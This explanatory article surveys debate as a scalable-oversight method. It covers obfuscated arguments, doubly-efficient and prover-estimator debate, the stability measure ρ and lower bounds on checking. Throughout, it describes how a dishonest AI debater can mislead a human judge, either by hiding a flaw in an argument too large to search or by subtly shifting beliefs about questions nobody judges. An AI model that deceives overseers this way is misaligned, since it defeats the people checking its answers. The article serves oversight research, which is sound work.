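- If B is true, then A is true.
- If the claim above is true, then A is true.

Both claims are true when A is true, but when A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. She can defend claim 2 in the same way with a third statement. The argument then has four claims at the bottom. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten splits there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

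Alice looks for a sub-claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The sub-claim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and it must help support her answer if the judge assumes it. If she repeats this many times, she either ends up defending something true or collects substantial false claims that she is allowed to assume, from which she can argue for almost anything.

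Giving Bob the same knowledge as Alice doesn't solve this, because the recipe works best with statements that neither of them can settle. More errors in the argument would help Bob. If 100 of the 1,024 claims at the bottom were false, a random path would reach a false one about 10% of the time, and a few repeated debates would probably expose Alice.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw in it. The argument must be either small or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only when many of its steps are wrong. Debaters limited to polynomial time can therefore convince a judge only of answers in MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can make random choices, and is far short of PSPACE. A reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance and then quote each other's unsupported statements.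 The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out in full.

### How common is it?

The evidence that obfuscated arguments are a serious problem comes from a small number of debates about physics. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The honest debaters might also have done better with different arguments, such as ones that used several independent lines of evidence and so depended less on any one step. But the experiments could also understate the danger, because AI systems may be better than people at building obfuscated arguments. Debaters came upon the problem while looking for ways to win, without anyone setting out to demonstrate it, which suggests to Brown-Cohen and colleagues that training could lead AI debaters to it too.

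Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscation to be a significant problem in their 2023 debates about short stories. They classed only 4% of the debates that judges got wrong as hard for an attentive judge to follow. This is weak evidence about obfuscation, since every step of an obfuscated argument can be easy to follow. Their task also gave dishonest debaters less opportunity to obfuscate than the physics experiments did. Both debaters had the whole story, so an honest debater who suspected a false claim could search for a passage that contradicted it. Debaters could also quote the story and judges could ask questions, neither of which was part of the physics experiments. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed stronger strategies, and they recommend watching for obfuscation on harder questions.

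Irving wrote in 2025 that later experiments on scalable oversight have been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He meant the field in general, but the criticism fits debates about short stories, where debaters seldom face a search they cannot complete. He added in the August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that current models can manage only a few turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy decays, whereas people can exchange dozens or hundreds of points. If so, experiments with AI debaters are also weak evidence of what more capable ones would do. Researchers could settle the matter by asking skilled debaters to build obfuscated arguments in several fields, then measuring how often equally skilled opponents find the flaw.

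Irving said in the same interview that there is still no good solution, although he and other theorists have designed protocols that block obfuscated arguments for some classes of problem. Li and colleagues, who designed one of these protocols, call obfuscated arguments a "major obstacle" for earlier theory. Irving also thinks that any method of scalable oversight could run into them. In iterated amplification, for example, a model answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and combining the answers. A bad split can include questions that the model does not know how to answer, and a supervisor cannot always tell it from a good split without working through the whole tree of questions.

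## Can an honest debater win with no more computing power than a dishonest one?

An obfuscated argument takes little computing power to build but can take an infeasible amount to refute. Theorists have tried to reduce this imbalance by changing the rules of debate. In doubly-efficient debate (2023), the first debater must write out the whole argument so that the opponent can check every step. Prover-estimator debate (2025) leaves most of the argument unwritten, but the opponent only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, not find the flaw. The first debater must then show where those estimates are wrong.

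### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, take the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts. Companies and governments have lost millions of dollars over misplaced commas, so every passage has to be right, but no developer can pay an expert to read a whole contract for each training example. The protocol assumes that there is a procedure for checking the contract, in ordinary language, which a person with unlimited patience could follow. The debate then has three steps:

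1. Alice follows the procedure and records every step. Where it calls for human judgment, she records the answer she expects a person to give.
2. Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong, along with the earlier steps it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those steps. Alice wins if the disputed step is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

If Alice's answer is right and her record is honest, Bob can't name a step that fails. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by following the procedure himself and comparing the results.

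The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. For a procedure of T steps, the honest debater needs computing time proportional to T log T, little more than it takes to follow the procedure once. The number of questions a person has to answer stays constant however long the procedure is. The debaters rely on their own predictions of human judgment while they argue, so the number of human ratings needed for training does not grow with the length of the record either.

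Obfuscation fails here because Alice must write out her whole argument, so she cannot hide a flaw in an unwritten part. To defend the false claim that a product of two 300-digit primes is prime, she would have to write out all of the trial divisions, about 10<sup>300</sup>.

This also means more work for honest debaters. In the pull request example, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. With q sub-claims at each split, an argument d splits deep has q<sup>d</sup> leaves, which is ten billion if both numbers are ten. Li and colleagues point out that the judge may need to answer only one question, but the debaters need time proportional to q<sup>d</sup>, which is infeasible in most cases. Recursive debate was attractive because Alice had to expand only the branch under dispute. The 2023 protocol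 lacks that advantage, and it cannot help with a computation whose human-checkable record would be too long for anyone to write.

### When people disagree

People disagree on questions such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. In a version of the protocol for such questions, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, for example three in four. The debaters then draw an answer at random using that probability and go on to the next step. Each supplies a random number for the draw, so neither can control the result. If Bob thinks the probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge's side asks people the question many times. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her stated probability.

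Small errors could add up over a long procedure, so the theorem includes a measure of sensitivity, K. If the probability of a "yes" on each question changes by at most a small amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times that amount. The number of human answers needed grows with K<sup>2</sup>. In the worst case, K is about as large as T, the number of steps, and the protocol saves no human answers.

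Even when K is 1, the constants in the proof require Alice's estimate to be within 1/600 of the measured share, and the judge's side would need about 20 million answers to check it. This number is constant only in the sense that it does not grow with the length of the argument. A tighter proof would probably make it much smaller. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also verified a version of this theorem, with different constants, in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

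The tolerance for small errors also lets a debater influence what people believe about a question that nobody is judging. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debater who has to establish that a bridge is unsafe and also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance is to blame. They prove that Alice can shift each of her probabilities by too little for Bob to object, with almost no effect on her chance of winning, and that over a long debate the shifts add up to a clear signal. The verdict on the bridge is still correct. Letting Bob object to the average of many recent probabilities makes this kind of influence harder, but the judge has to do more checking.

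### Making the prover find the error

Prover-estimator debate goes back to recursion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call Alice the prover and Bob the estimator, and the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
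3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim.
4. A random draw with Bob's probabilities marks each sub-claim true or false, and the aggregator turns these marks into a result for the claim. This tests whether Bob's new estimates agree with his previous one.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim.
6. At a leaf, the judge's answer takes the place of the random draw.

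In each test, Alice gains or loses a stake multiplied by the difference between Bob's probability and the result (1 for true, 0 for false). She gains if she named the right direction, loses if she named the wrong one, and gets nothing if she said "about right". Bob's payoff is always the opposite of hers. Suppose Bob gave a claim a 20% chance, Alice said this was too low, and his estimates for the sub-claims imply 70%. On average, she gains half the stake.

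The stakes rise as the debate goes on. The stake is 1/ρ<sup>2</sup> at the second-to-last split, 1/ρ at the last split, and 1 at the leaf. Here ρ is the stability of the argument, which means that if Bob's probability for every sub-claim is within some small distance of the truth, the result for the claim is off by at most ρ times that distance. Alice also receives an opening reward of 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> if a random draw using Bob's first probability matches her answer.

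In earlier recursive protocols, Bob chose which sub-claim to dispute and lost if he chose a true one. Now Alice chooses, and she has to identify something Bob got wrong, which she can't do if neither of them can find the flaw in her argument.

### One hidden lie

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one sub-claim is false. Both debaters know that the main claim is false, but neither knows which sub-claim is the false one. Under the old rules, Bob would have a one in ten chance of picking it.

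Under the new rules, he gives the claim a probability of zero, so Alice gets no opening reward. He then says that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each has a 1/q chance, or 10%, of being the false one. Every draw therefore contains a false sub-claim, which makes the claim false, consistent with the zero probability he gave it.

Alice now picks a sub-claim for the judge to check. If she says Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 in the one where it is false, for an average of zero. If she says 90% is too high, the gains and losses are reversed and the average is still zero. If she instead splits the sub-claim and hides the flaw again in the same way, Bob's error at the next level will usually be only 1/q<sup>2</sup>, or 1%.

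If Bob treated the ten sub-claims as independent, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them hold would be 35%. That contradicts his opening estimate of zero, and Alice could exploit the difference. The protocol therefore lets each estimate depend on the answers drawn so far, so after nine true sub-claims Bob can say that the tenth must be false.

Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. A reviewer might fail if required to name a bug, but could honestly give low odds that the code works.

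In most obfuscated arguments, Bob will not know how many sub-claims are false. The general proof finds probabilities for him by repeated correction. It starts by treating every combination of true and false sub-claims as equally likely, then looks for a test that can, on average, distinguish Bob's probabilities from the real answers using only a few calls to Alice's strategy. Whenever such a test exists, the proof adjusts the probabilities to reduce the difference and looks again. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left. Alice's method of choosing a sub-claim and a direction is one of the tests considered, so by then she can gain almost nothing from it.

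Nobody could carry out this construction, because every adjustment requires the true answers, but it proves that a good strategy of limited size exists for Bob. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the existence of a winning strategy does not imply that debaters can learn it.

### Why an honest prover still wins

Bob could also give low probabilities when Alice is telling the truth. Suppose her claim is true, ρ is 4, there are three splits, and Bob opens with a probability of zero. This denies Alice the opening reward of 1/256. But a judge will eventually rule on a leaf, and all of Alice's leaves are true, so Bob has to give an accurate probability at some point or be wrong when the judge rules.

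The dishonest debater can give correct estimates for the sub-claims, which then contradict his opening estimate. Or he can keep his estimates consistent by spreading the error over the sub-claims, so that no single estimate is far off. Stability limits how thinly he can spread it. When ρ is 4, at least one sub-claim must carry a quarter of the error, and Alice picks that one.

| Where Bob returns to the truth | Stake | Bob's error by then | Cost to Bob |
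|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |
| Second split | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Third split | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Never (the judge checks the leaf) | 1 | 1/64 | 1/64 |

By lying, Bob avoids losing 1/256, but he loses 1/64 whenever the lie ends. His best reply to an honest prover is therefore to be honest too, which leaves her with 1/256.

A fragile argument would not protect her in this way. If a claim depends on 100 sub-claims all being true, Bob can say that exactly one is false and be off by only 1% on each. After three such splits, his error on each sub-claim is one in a million.

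### The theorem and its conditions

Completeness requires stability and provability. An argument is provable if Alice has a single strategy that correctly answers the original question, every sub-claim and every leaf. She needs such a strategy because she has to pick the sub-claim where Bob is furthest from the truth. Irving explained in the discussion of the protocol that, without the provability condition, an algebraic trick could make any problem count as stable by rewriting it so that every sub-claim has plenty of independent evidence. The trick doesn't help an AI that doesn't know the answers to the rewritten sub-claims.

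If an argument meets both conditions, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> against any Bob, however powerful. Soundness needs neither condition. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

> (share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η,

where η is a small advantage that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. So if Alice lies with an obfuscated or fragile argument, she still does not profit on average.

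Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two results for a game in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply. At any approximate equilibrium, Alice answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly. The 5ε allows for up to ε of the questions lacking a provable argument and another ε lacking a stable one. Bob's imperfect estimates account for a further ε, and the remaining 2ε is there because the equilibrium is only approximate. With ε at 1%, Alice is right more than 95% of the time.

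The guarantee holds only on average over questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of problems that has neither limitation.

### How much computing Bob needs

The theorem measures Bob's computing power by how often he has to run Alice's strategy. This makes the comparison fair even when the sub-claims are intractable, because Bob never has to solve a problem that Alice could not. But he does need more computing power than she does. The number of calls grows in proportion to

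> q · 2<sup>3q</sup> · n · d<sup>2</sup> / η<sup>2</sup>,

where n is the length of the question in bits. The exponential term is there because q sub-claims have 2<sup>q</sup> possible combinations of answers, and Bob's strategy has to keep track of a probability for each one. For three sub-claims, 2<sup>3q</sup> is 512, and for ten it is over a billion. The width therefore has to be a small constant.

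The other large term is η. With a ρ of 4 and three splits, an honest prover is assured only 1/256, while one wrong call at the leaf can lose her almost 1. For the 5ε guarantee, η must be even smaller, at ε/256. If ε is 1%, then η is 1/25,600 and 1/η<sup>2</sup> is about 655 million.

Each extra split multiplies 1/η<sup>2</sup> by ρ<sup>2</sup>, which is 16 in this example, and multiplies the size of the full argument by q. On this bound, Bob's work grows more slowly than the full argument only if each split has at least 17 sub-claims, and with 17, 2<sup>3q</sup> already exceeds 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>. The bound comes from one construction, and a trained estimator might need far less work, but as it stands the theorem is better evidence that obfuscation can be overcome in principle than that this method is practical.

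A gap of 1/256 is still large compared with what ordinary recursive debate offers. With three splits and 99 sub-claims at each, a Bob who picks at random exposes a lone error once in 970,299 debates. Prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> debates, which is 64 for three splits when ρ is 4. However, the honest prover's assured reward shrinks with depth, to about one in four million at ten splits.

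### The corrected theorem

The main theorem in the first preprint, from June 2025, relied on a faulty definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a correction in July 2026.

The original definition limited Bob's error on each sub-claim given the answers to the earlier ones. Errors within this limit are close to independent, so a majority vote over many sub-claims is almost always right. An argument could therefore have a ρ below 1, meaning that errors shrink as they pass from the sub-claims to the conclusion.

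But Bob can make his errors come in clusters. In a majority vote over 99 true sub-claims, for example, he can say there is a 1.98% chance that 50 of them, chosen at random, are all false. His error on each sub-claim is then only 1%, but his error on the majority is 1.98%, nearly twice as large. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each sub-claim and allows for such clusters, so ρ is at least 1 and measures how fast errors can grow.

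| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stability (ρ) | Below 1 | 1 or more |
| Growth of the stakes per round | 8/ε | ρ |
| Honest prover's assured reward | (1 − ε) / (8/ε)<sup>d+1</sup> | 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> |
| Exponential term in Bob's cost | 2<sup>2q</sup> | 2<sup>3q</sup> |
| Correct answers at equilibrium | More than 1 − 4ε | More than 1 − 5ε |

The revised version keeps the outline of the protocol and the finding that soundness does not depend on stability. Bob needs more computing power than before, and the accuracy guarantee is slightly weaker. The honest prover's reward no longer depends on ε, which is an improvement because, with ε at 1% and three splits, the first version assured her a reward of only about one part in 400 billion.

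### Barnes's objection

In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes wrote that she was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the title a bit misleading. Irving agreed, and said that he and his colleagues hoped to see more experiments with human participants and to build datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments.

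Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, asked Barnes to explain. She answered that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post. She had always seen completeness as the problem, because a judge can always get soundness by ignoring suspicious arguments.

The theorem supports her on this point. Suppose Alice uses the argument from intervals for a large prime number. Both debaters know from the fast test that every sub-claim is true. The argument is provable but fragile, because a single factor anywhere would overturn it. Bob can spread his doubt thinly over the intervals, and Alice earns very little for being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot accurately judge some problems even when both debaters know the answer.

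Still, the protocol rewards honest arguments that are long and stable, as well as ignoring suspicious ones. Whether this helps in practice depends on how many true claims have stable arguments.

Barnes hopes for a protocol that could detect when debaters would know which branch held the flaw if there were one. In the prime number example they would, because they could immediately tell whether a proposed step was correct. Prover-estimator debate does not use this ability. Li and colleagues likewise ask whether a protocol could achieve more by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

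### Debaters of unequal ability

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the protocol needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". In the theorem, Bob has this guarantee because he can run Alice's strategy. In practice, the two debaters could be copies of the same model, and Bob could have access to Alice's context or reasoning. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against. Doubly-efficient debate tolerates an opponent with unlimited computing power, but the honest debater must still predict human judgments accurately.

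Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally able AIs, or on one of them being truthful. The theorems assume only that truthfulness is rewarded, not that either debater is truthful. Chen and colleagues worry that truthfulness may not be rewarded in a given setting, and they propose removing the second debater.

In one protocol, a single AI carries out a procedure that depends on many human judgments. It commits to its record of the answers before it learns which ones the judge will check. This works if the procedure is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the answers would not change the result. For example, if the result stays correct when up to 1% of the answers are wrong, a false result requires more than 1% to be wrong. A random sample of 300 answers would then include at least one wrong answer about 95% of the time.

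The method fails without robustness or some special mathematical structure in the answers. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol with a single AI can efficiently check every procedure that relies on black-box judgments. If one wrong answer among a million can change the result, the judge has to check them all. A second debater can point to the wrong answer, as Bob does in doubly-efficient debate, but only if Alice has written down all million answers.

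## Which arguments are too fragile for a debate to check?

Suppose the debaters agree to decide whether a statistical assumption is justified by a majority vote of the 99 published papers on it. If 66 papers support the assumption, at least 17 of those would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. If only 50 support it, one wrong paper is enough. A judge who looks at a few papers learns a lot in the first case and very little in the second.

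Li and colleagues built a debate protocol around this difference. They also proved that, with black-box access to human judgment, no protocol of the same kind can do much better. Their protocol depends on stability (ρ), the same measure of fragility that prover-estimator debate uses.

### Measuring fragility

An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, even if the errors are correlated.

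Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that this is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists already used to study how many questions a judge must ask to check an untrusted proof. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims whose answers, if all of them are reversed together, reverse the conclusion. When 66 of 99 papers support the claim, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block. The fractional block sensitivity is the solution to a linear program, which is a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under limits that are also sums. Give each sensitive block B a weight w<sub>B</sub> of zero or more, and

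> maximise the total of all the w<sub>B</sub>, while the blocks that contain any one sub-claim have weights adding up to at most 1.

In the example, each unit of weight on a block of 17 papers uses up 17 units of allowance. The 66 supporting papers have 66 units between them, so the largest possible total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9. This maximum equals ρ because, if someone reverses each block B with probability ε × w<sub>B</sub>, no paper is wrong with probability above ε, and the conclusion is wrong with probability ε times the total weight.

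Every linear program has a twin with the same solution, called its dual. In this case, the dual gives each sub-claim i a weight t<sub>i</sub> of zero or more, and the task is to

> minimise the total of all the t<sub>i</sub>, while the sub-claims in every sensitive block have weights adding up to at least 1.

Each of the 66 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get zero, so the total is 66/17 again. These weights tell a checker where to look. For votes of different sizes, the calculation gives:

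| Alice's claim about 99 papers | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Chance that one weighted pick finds an error, if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 support it, and a majority is enough | 50 | 2.0 | At least 51% |
| 66 support it, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| 55 support it, and a majority is enough | 6 | 9.2 | At least 11% |
| 50 support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
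| All 99 support it, and all must | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |

The value of ρ depends on the answers as well as on the aggregator. If Alice says that a program works because all 99 of its functions work, ρ is 99. If she says that the program is broken because function 12 fails, ρ is 1, because only reversing her answer about function 12 would change the conclusion. A judge can therefore check a claim that something has a specific fault with much less work than a claim that it has none.

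### Picking a sub-claim by weight

The protocol sets a limit on ρ in advance and runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the original question.
2. She splits the current claim into sub-claims and answers each one. If the aggregator does not turn these answers into the answer she has already given for the current claim, she loses.
3. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If ρ is above the limit, she loses.
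4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with a probability proportional to its weight t<sub>i</sub>, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim.
5. At a leaf, Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer, and Bob wins if not.

A person must also be able to verify easily that the sub-claims would settle the claim. The aggregator can reject a split that is too hard to verify, and the debater who proposed it loses. This stops Alice from defending a faulty program by pointing out that each of its functions works in isolation.

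If Alice lies about the original question, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>, where d is the number of splits. To prove this, suppose her answer to the current claim is wrong, and let W be the set of sub-claims she has answered wrongly. Correct answers to all the sub-claims would give the correct conclusion, so reversing her answers in W would change her conclusion. This makes W a sensitive block, so its weights add up to at least 1, while all the weights add up to at most ρ. Bob's pick therefore lands in W with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice then has to defend another wrong answer one level down. The same reasoning applies at each of the d splits, and if every pick lands on a wrong answer, the judge contradicts her at the leaf.

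Here Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims. He never needs to know which of them are false. In the 2018 proof he had to steer the debate towards a false one, and an obfuscated argument prevents him from doing that.

With a ρ of 4 and three splits, one run has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a lie. The chance that 293 independent runs all miss it is (63/64)<sup>293</sup>, or about 1%. By comparison, a full tree with 99 sub-claims at each split has 970,299 leaves. If Alice's argument is stable and the judge makes no mistakes, she wins every run when she is honest, so a single loss exposes a lie.

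The debaters save less work than the judge does. In each of 293 runs, an honest Alice answers 99 sub-claims at each of the three splits, for a total of about 87,000 answers. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge would make one ruling, but Alice would have to write out all 970,299 leaves. The new protocol reduces her work by a factor of about 11 but requires 292 more rulings from the judge.

The protocol works for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, and Alice still has to know the correct answer to every sub-claim. But it can handle claims split into many more sub-claims. The proven bound on Bob's work in prover-estimator debate includes 2<sup>3q</sup>, which has 90 digits when there are 99 sub-claims. In the new protocol, he only has to solve the dual program. That could also be a huge task if the aggregator is irregular, since there may be up to 2<sup>q</sup> blocks, but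 for a vote, the solution just gives all the supporting papers equal weight.

Following the protocol honestly is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it is their best choice whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.

### A limit on every protocol of this kind

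Li and colleagues proved that, in their model, no search for a lie can do much better than random picks. This holds even when Bob is honest, he and the judge act as a single checker, and the checker sees the whole tree of sub-claims from the start. The checker can also talk to Alice for as long as it likes and choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. Its only restriction is that it can ask the human-judgment oracle at most m leaf questions.

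Two oracles can agree on every leaf outside one set and differ enough on that set to reverse the conclusion. A checker that never queries the set gets the same answers from both oracles, so it gives the same verdict for both and is wrong about one of them. The theorem states that if every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then for any checker there is such a set that it queries with probability at most m/ρ<sup>d</sup>.

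In the simplest case, a claim is true only if all 99 of its leaves hold, so one false leaf reverses the conclusion. If the checker asks 50 questions, its chances of looking at each leaf add up to at most 50, so there is at least one leaf it has at most a 50/99 chance of looking at. The full proof uses the same averaging argument, with the weights w<sub>B</sub> used to spread the possible sets across the leaves.

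A checker that is right with a probability of at least 1 − ε under both oracles therefore needs

> m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ<sup>d</sup>

questions. With a ρ of 4, three splits and 99% reliability, that is at least 63. The protocol uses 293, so a better one could cut the number by a factor of at most about five.

This count includes both Bob's questions and the judge's, so the theorem limits the total work of the checking side. In practice, Bob would mostly predict what a person would say, so we can infer little from the theorem about how many rulings a person has to make. The theorem is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge makes one ruling because Bob has already gone through the whole record.

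The theorem also allows the two oracles to differ on any set of leaves, but human judgments follow patterns. Someone who accepts the sampling method in one study will usually accept it in another, and a Bob who knows such patterns might be able to guess where a flaw would be. The bound doesn't hold if several leaves contain the same question. If all 66 supporting papers rest on one dataset, a single question about the dataset may settle them all. And because the theorem takes the tree as given, Alice can still look for a more stable argument for the same claim.

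Li and colleagues suggest that relaxing the assumption that human judgment is a black box could lead to better protocols.

### What the black box costs

A 1992 theorem known as IP = PSPACE shows that, when there is no black box, a single AI can convince a judge with limited computing power of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Debate needs two AIs to reach the same class of problems.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual answers for 0 and 1, but the judge can also evaluate them at other numbers, such as x = 7 and y = 12. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so if the AI makes a false claim about a polynomial, the judge will almost certainly catch it by testing a random point in a large range.

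The method fails if the formula includes questions to a person. A judge can ask someone whether study 7 or study 8 has a clear flaw, but the arithmetic also requires answers for numbers that don't correspond to any study. Debate avoids this because the debaters choose only ordinary values and the judge evaluates the formula once at the end, asking a person if needed.

A result relativises if it still holds when everyone involved has access to the same black box. The 2018 theorem about debate relativises, but IP = PSPACE does not. Chen and colleagues cite the view of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is a rule of thumb for when people are the judges. If a known algorithm could replace the judge, stronger methods that don't relativise could be used again.

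So the second debater makes up for what the judge loses when human judgment is a black box, and no general method can do without a second debater. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that no method using short proofs from a single AI can verify every computation that consults a box giving a random answer to each new question, even if the AI and the judge can exchange messages, and even if the proof only has to resist cheaters with limited computing power.

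Chen and colleagues get around this result by assuming either that the computation is robust or that the oracle has a simple algebraic form. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. In that case, the AI commits to the answers cryptographically, and the judge needs to check only about 2/ε of them. Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption for human judgment, which is prone to error anyway. A developer could also add redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people.

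Robustness implies stability, since an ε-robust computation has a ρ of at most about 1/ε. But some stable arguments are not robust. For example, if Alice says that a program is broken because function 12 fails, one wrong answer about that function reverses her conclusion. A judge who checks one of the 99 functions at random has only a 1% chance of picking function 12, while Bob's weights lead straight to it.

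Suppose that in the tree with three splits, 66 of the 99 sub-claims under every true claim are true. At least 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 leaves, or about 0.5% of the total, would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. A single AI could commit to all 970,299 answers, and if the conclusion was false, a random sample of 908 would include a wrong answer 99% of the time. Debate would need about a third as many rulings and a tenth as many answers from Alice, but it would also need an opponent.

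The single-AI method also requires an explicit procedure fixed at the start, whereas Alice can choose her splits as the debate goes on. If the AI could break the cryptography, it could change its answers after learning which ones the judge will check. Chen and colleagues offer another version that is secure against an AI with unlimited computing power, but the judge has to do more work.

If the oracle has the right algebraic form, the judge needs to ask it only one question. The AI encodes its questions in one polynomial and the answers in another, and the judge compares them at a random point. A database such as the web could be put into this form, but a person could not, for the same reason that IP = PSPACE fails when the oracle is a person. The lower bound of Li and colleagues does not apply to oracles of this form, because changing a few values of a low-degree polynomial changes nearly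 all the others.

### Is it reasonable to reject fragile arguments?

Li and colleagues defend the limit on ρ as natural. They say people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments at every step and would fail if any one of them were wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that their protocol has to reject unstable arguments because it cannot separate the true ones from the false ones.

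Under this policy, the debate cannot recognise a close result in the vote over 99 papers. Suppose that exactly 50 papers support the claim and the limit on ρ is 4. If Alice reports this truthfully, Bob objects and she loses. To stay within the limit, she has to put at least 66 papers on one side. If she says that 66 support the claim, 16 of those answers are false, and Bob's pick exposes her 24% of the time. If she says that 66 do not support it, 17 are false, and he exposes her 26% of the time. So in a single run, Alice does better by exaggerating than by telling the truth, and exaggerating towards the wrong conclusion works almost as well as exaggerating towards the right one. Over 17 runs, Bob would catch either false report about 99% of the time.

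Honesty is Alice's best strategy in the theorem only if she has a stable argument for the truth. A developer could let her say that the vote is too close to call, but that answer also has to be stable. If 50 papers are in favour, the claim "between 34 and 65 papers support it" has a ρ of 6, because errors in either direction could overturn the claim.

A long mathematical proof is a harder case, because mathematicians do not regard it as a bad argument. Every step has to be right, so a proof that rests on 100 lemmas has a ρ of 100. Alice can meet a limit of 4 by dividing the proof into four parts, then each part into four, and so on. But a proof with a million steps would need ten levels of splitting, and 4<sup>10</sup> is 1,048,576. With 100 parts at each split, it would need three levels, and 100<sup>3</sup> is a million. However she divides the proof, ρ<sup>d</sup> is roughly the number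 of steps. One run would have about a one in a million chance of finding a lone error, so the judge would do better to read the whole proof.

Barnes, commenting on the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving in 2025, wrote that any proof that needs every step to be correct is "out". She was referring to the original definition of stability, which required errors to shrink on the way up the argument. The corrected definition does not exclude such proofs outright, but debating them takes no less work than checking every step.

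Adding more evidence for each step does not help either. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported that an argument can be made stable if each leaf has enough independent evidence, using a majority-vote technique that goes back to John von Neumann. A forum post by someone outside the field, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, examines what happens when the evidence is not independent. Nobody can verify independence by questioning the oracle. The corrected definition allows for errors that come in clusters, so independent evidence no longer makes an argument count as more stable. If a proof has 99 steps, and each rests on a unanimous vote of 99 pieces of evidence, the proof's overall sensitivity is 99 × 1.98, or about 196, compared with 99 without the votes.

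Mathematicians can rely on long proofs because a careful reader checks every step, not a random sample, and can usually recognise a false one. AI debaters could do the same under the rules of doubly-efficient debate, since a computer can easily write out and check a million steps. Debate can't check a fragile argument only if the full version is too long to write. As another solution, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for all mathematical sub-claims and using debate for the rest. Lean would check every step, and a person would only have to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original claim.

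They call it optimistic to hope that every relevant problem is either precise, like a mathematical proof, or supported by a lot of noisy evidence, like most scientific knowledge. Some arguments are both fuzzy and fragile. Li and colleagues motivate their work with the example of an AI agent carrying out a social science project. One unstated rule is that the agent must not calculate hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build its analysis around the most surprising one. A single breach could invalidate the finding, and recognising one takes human judgment.

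Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main example, a pull request, has the same problem, since one wrong function can break the program. They propose that Alice supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if no single test is convincing. These tests are good evidence of how the code usually behaves, but code that fails on one rare input could still pass them all.

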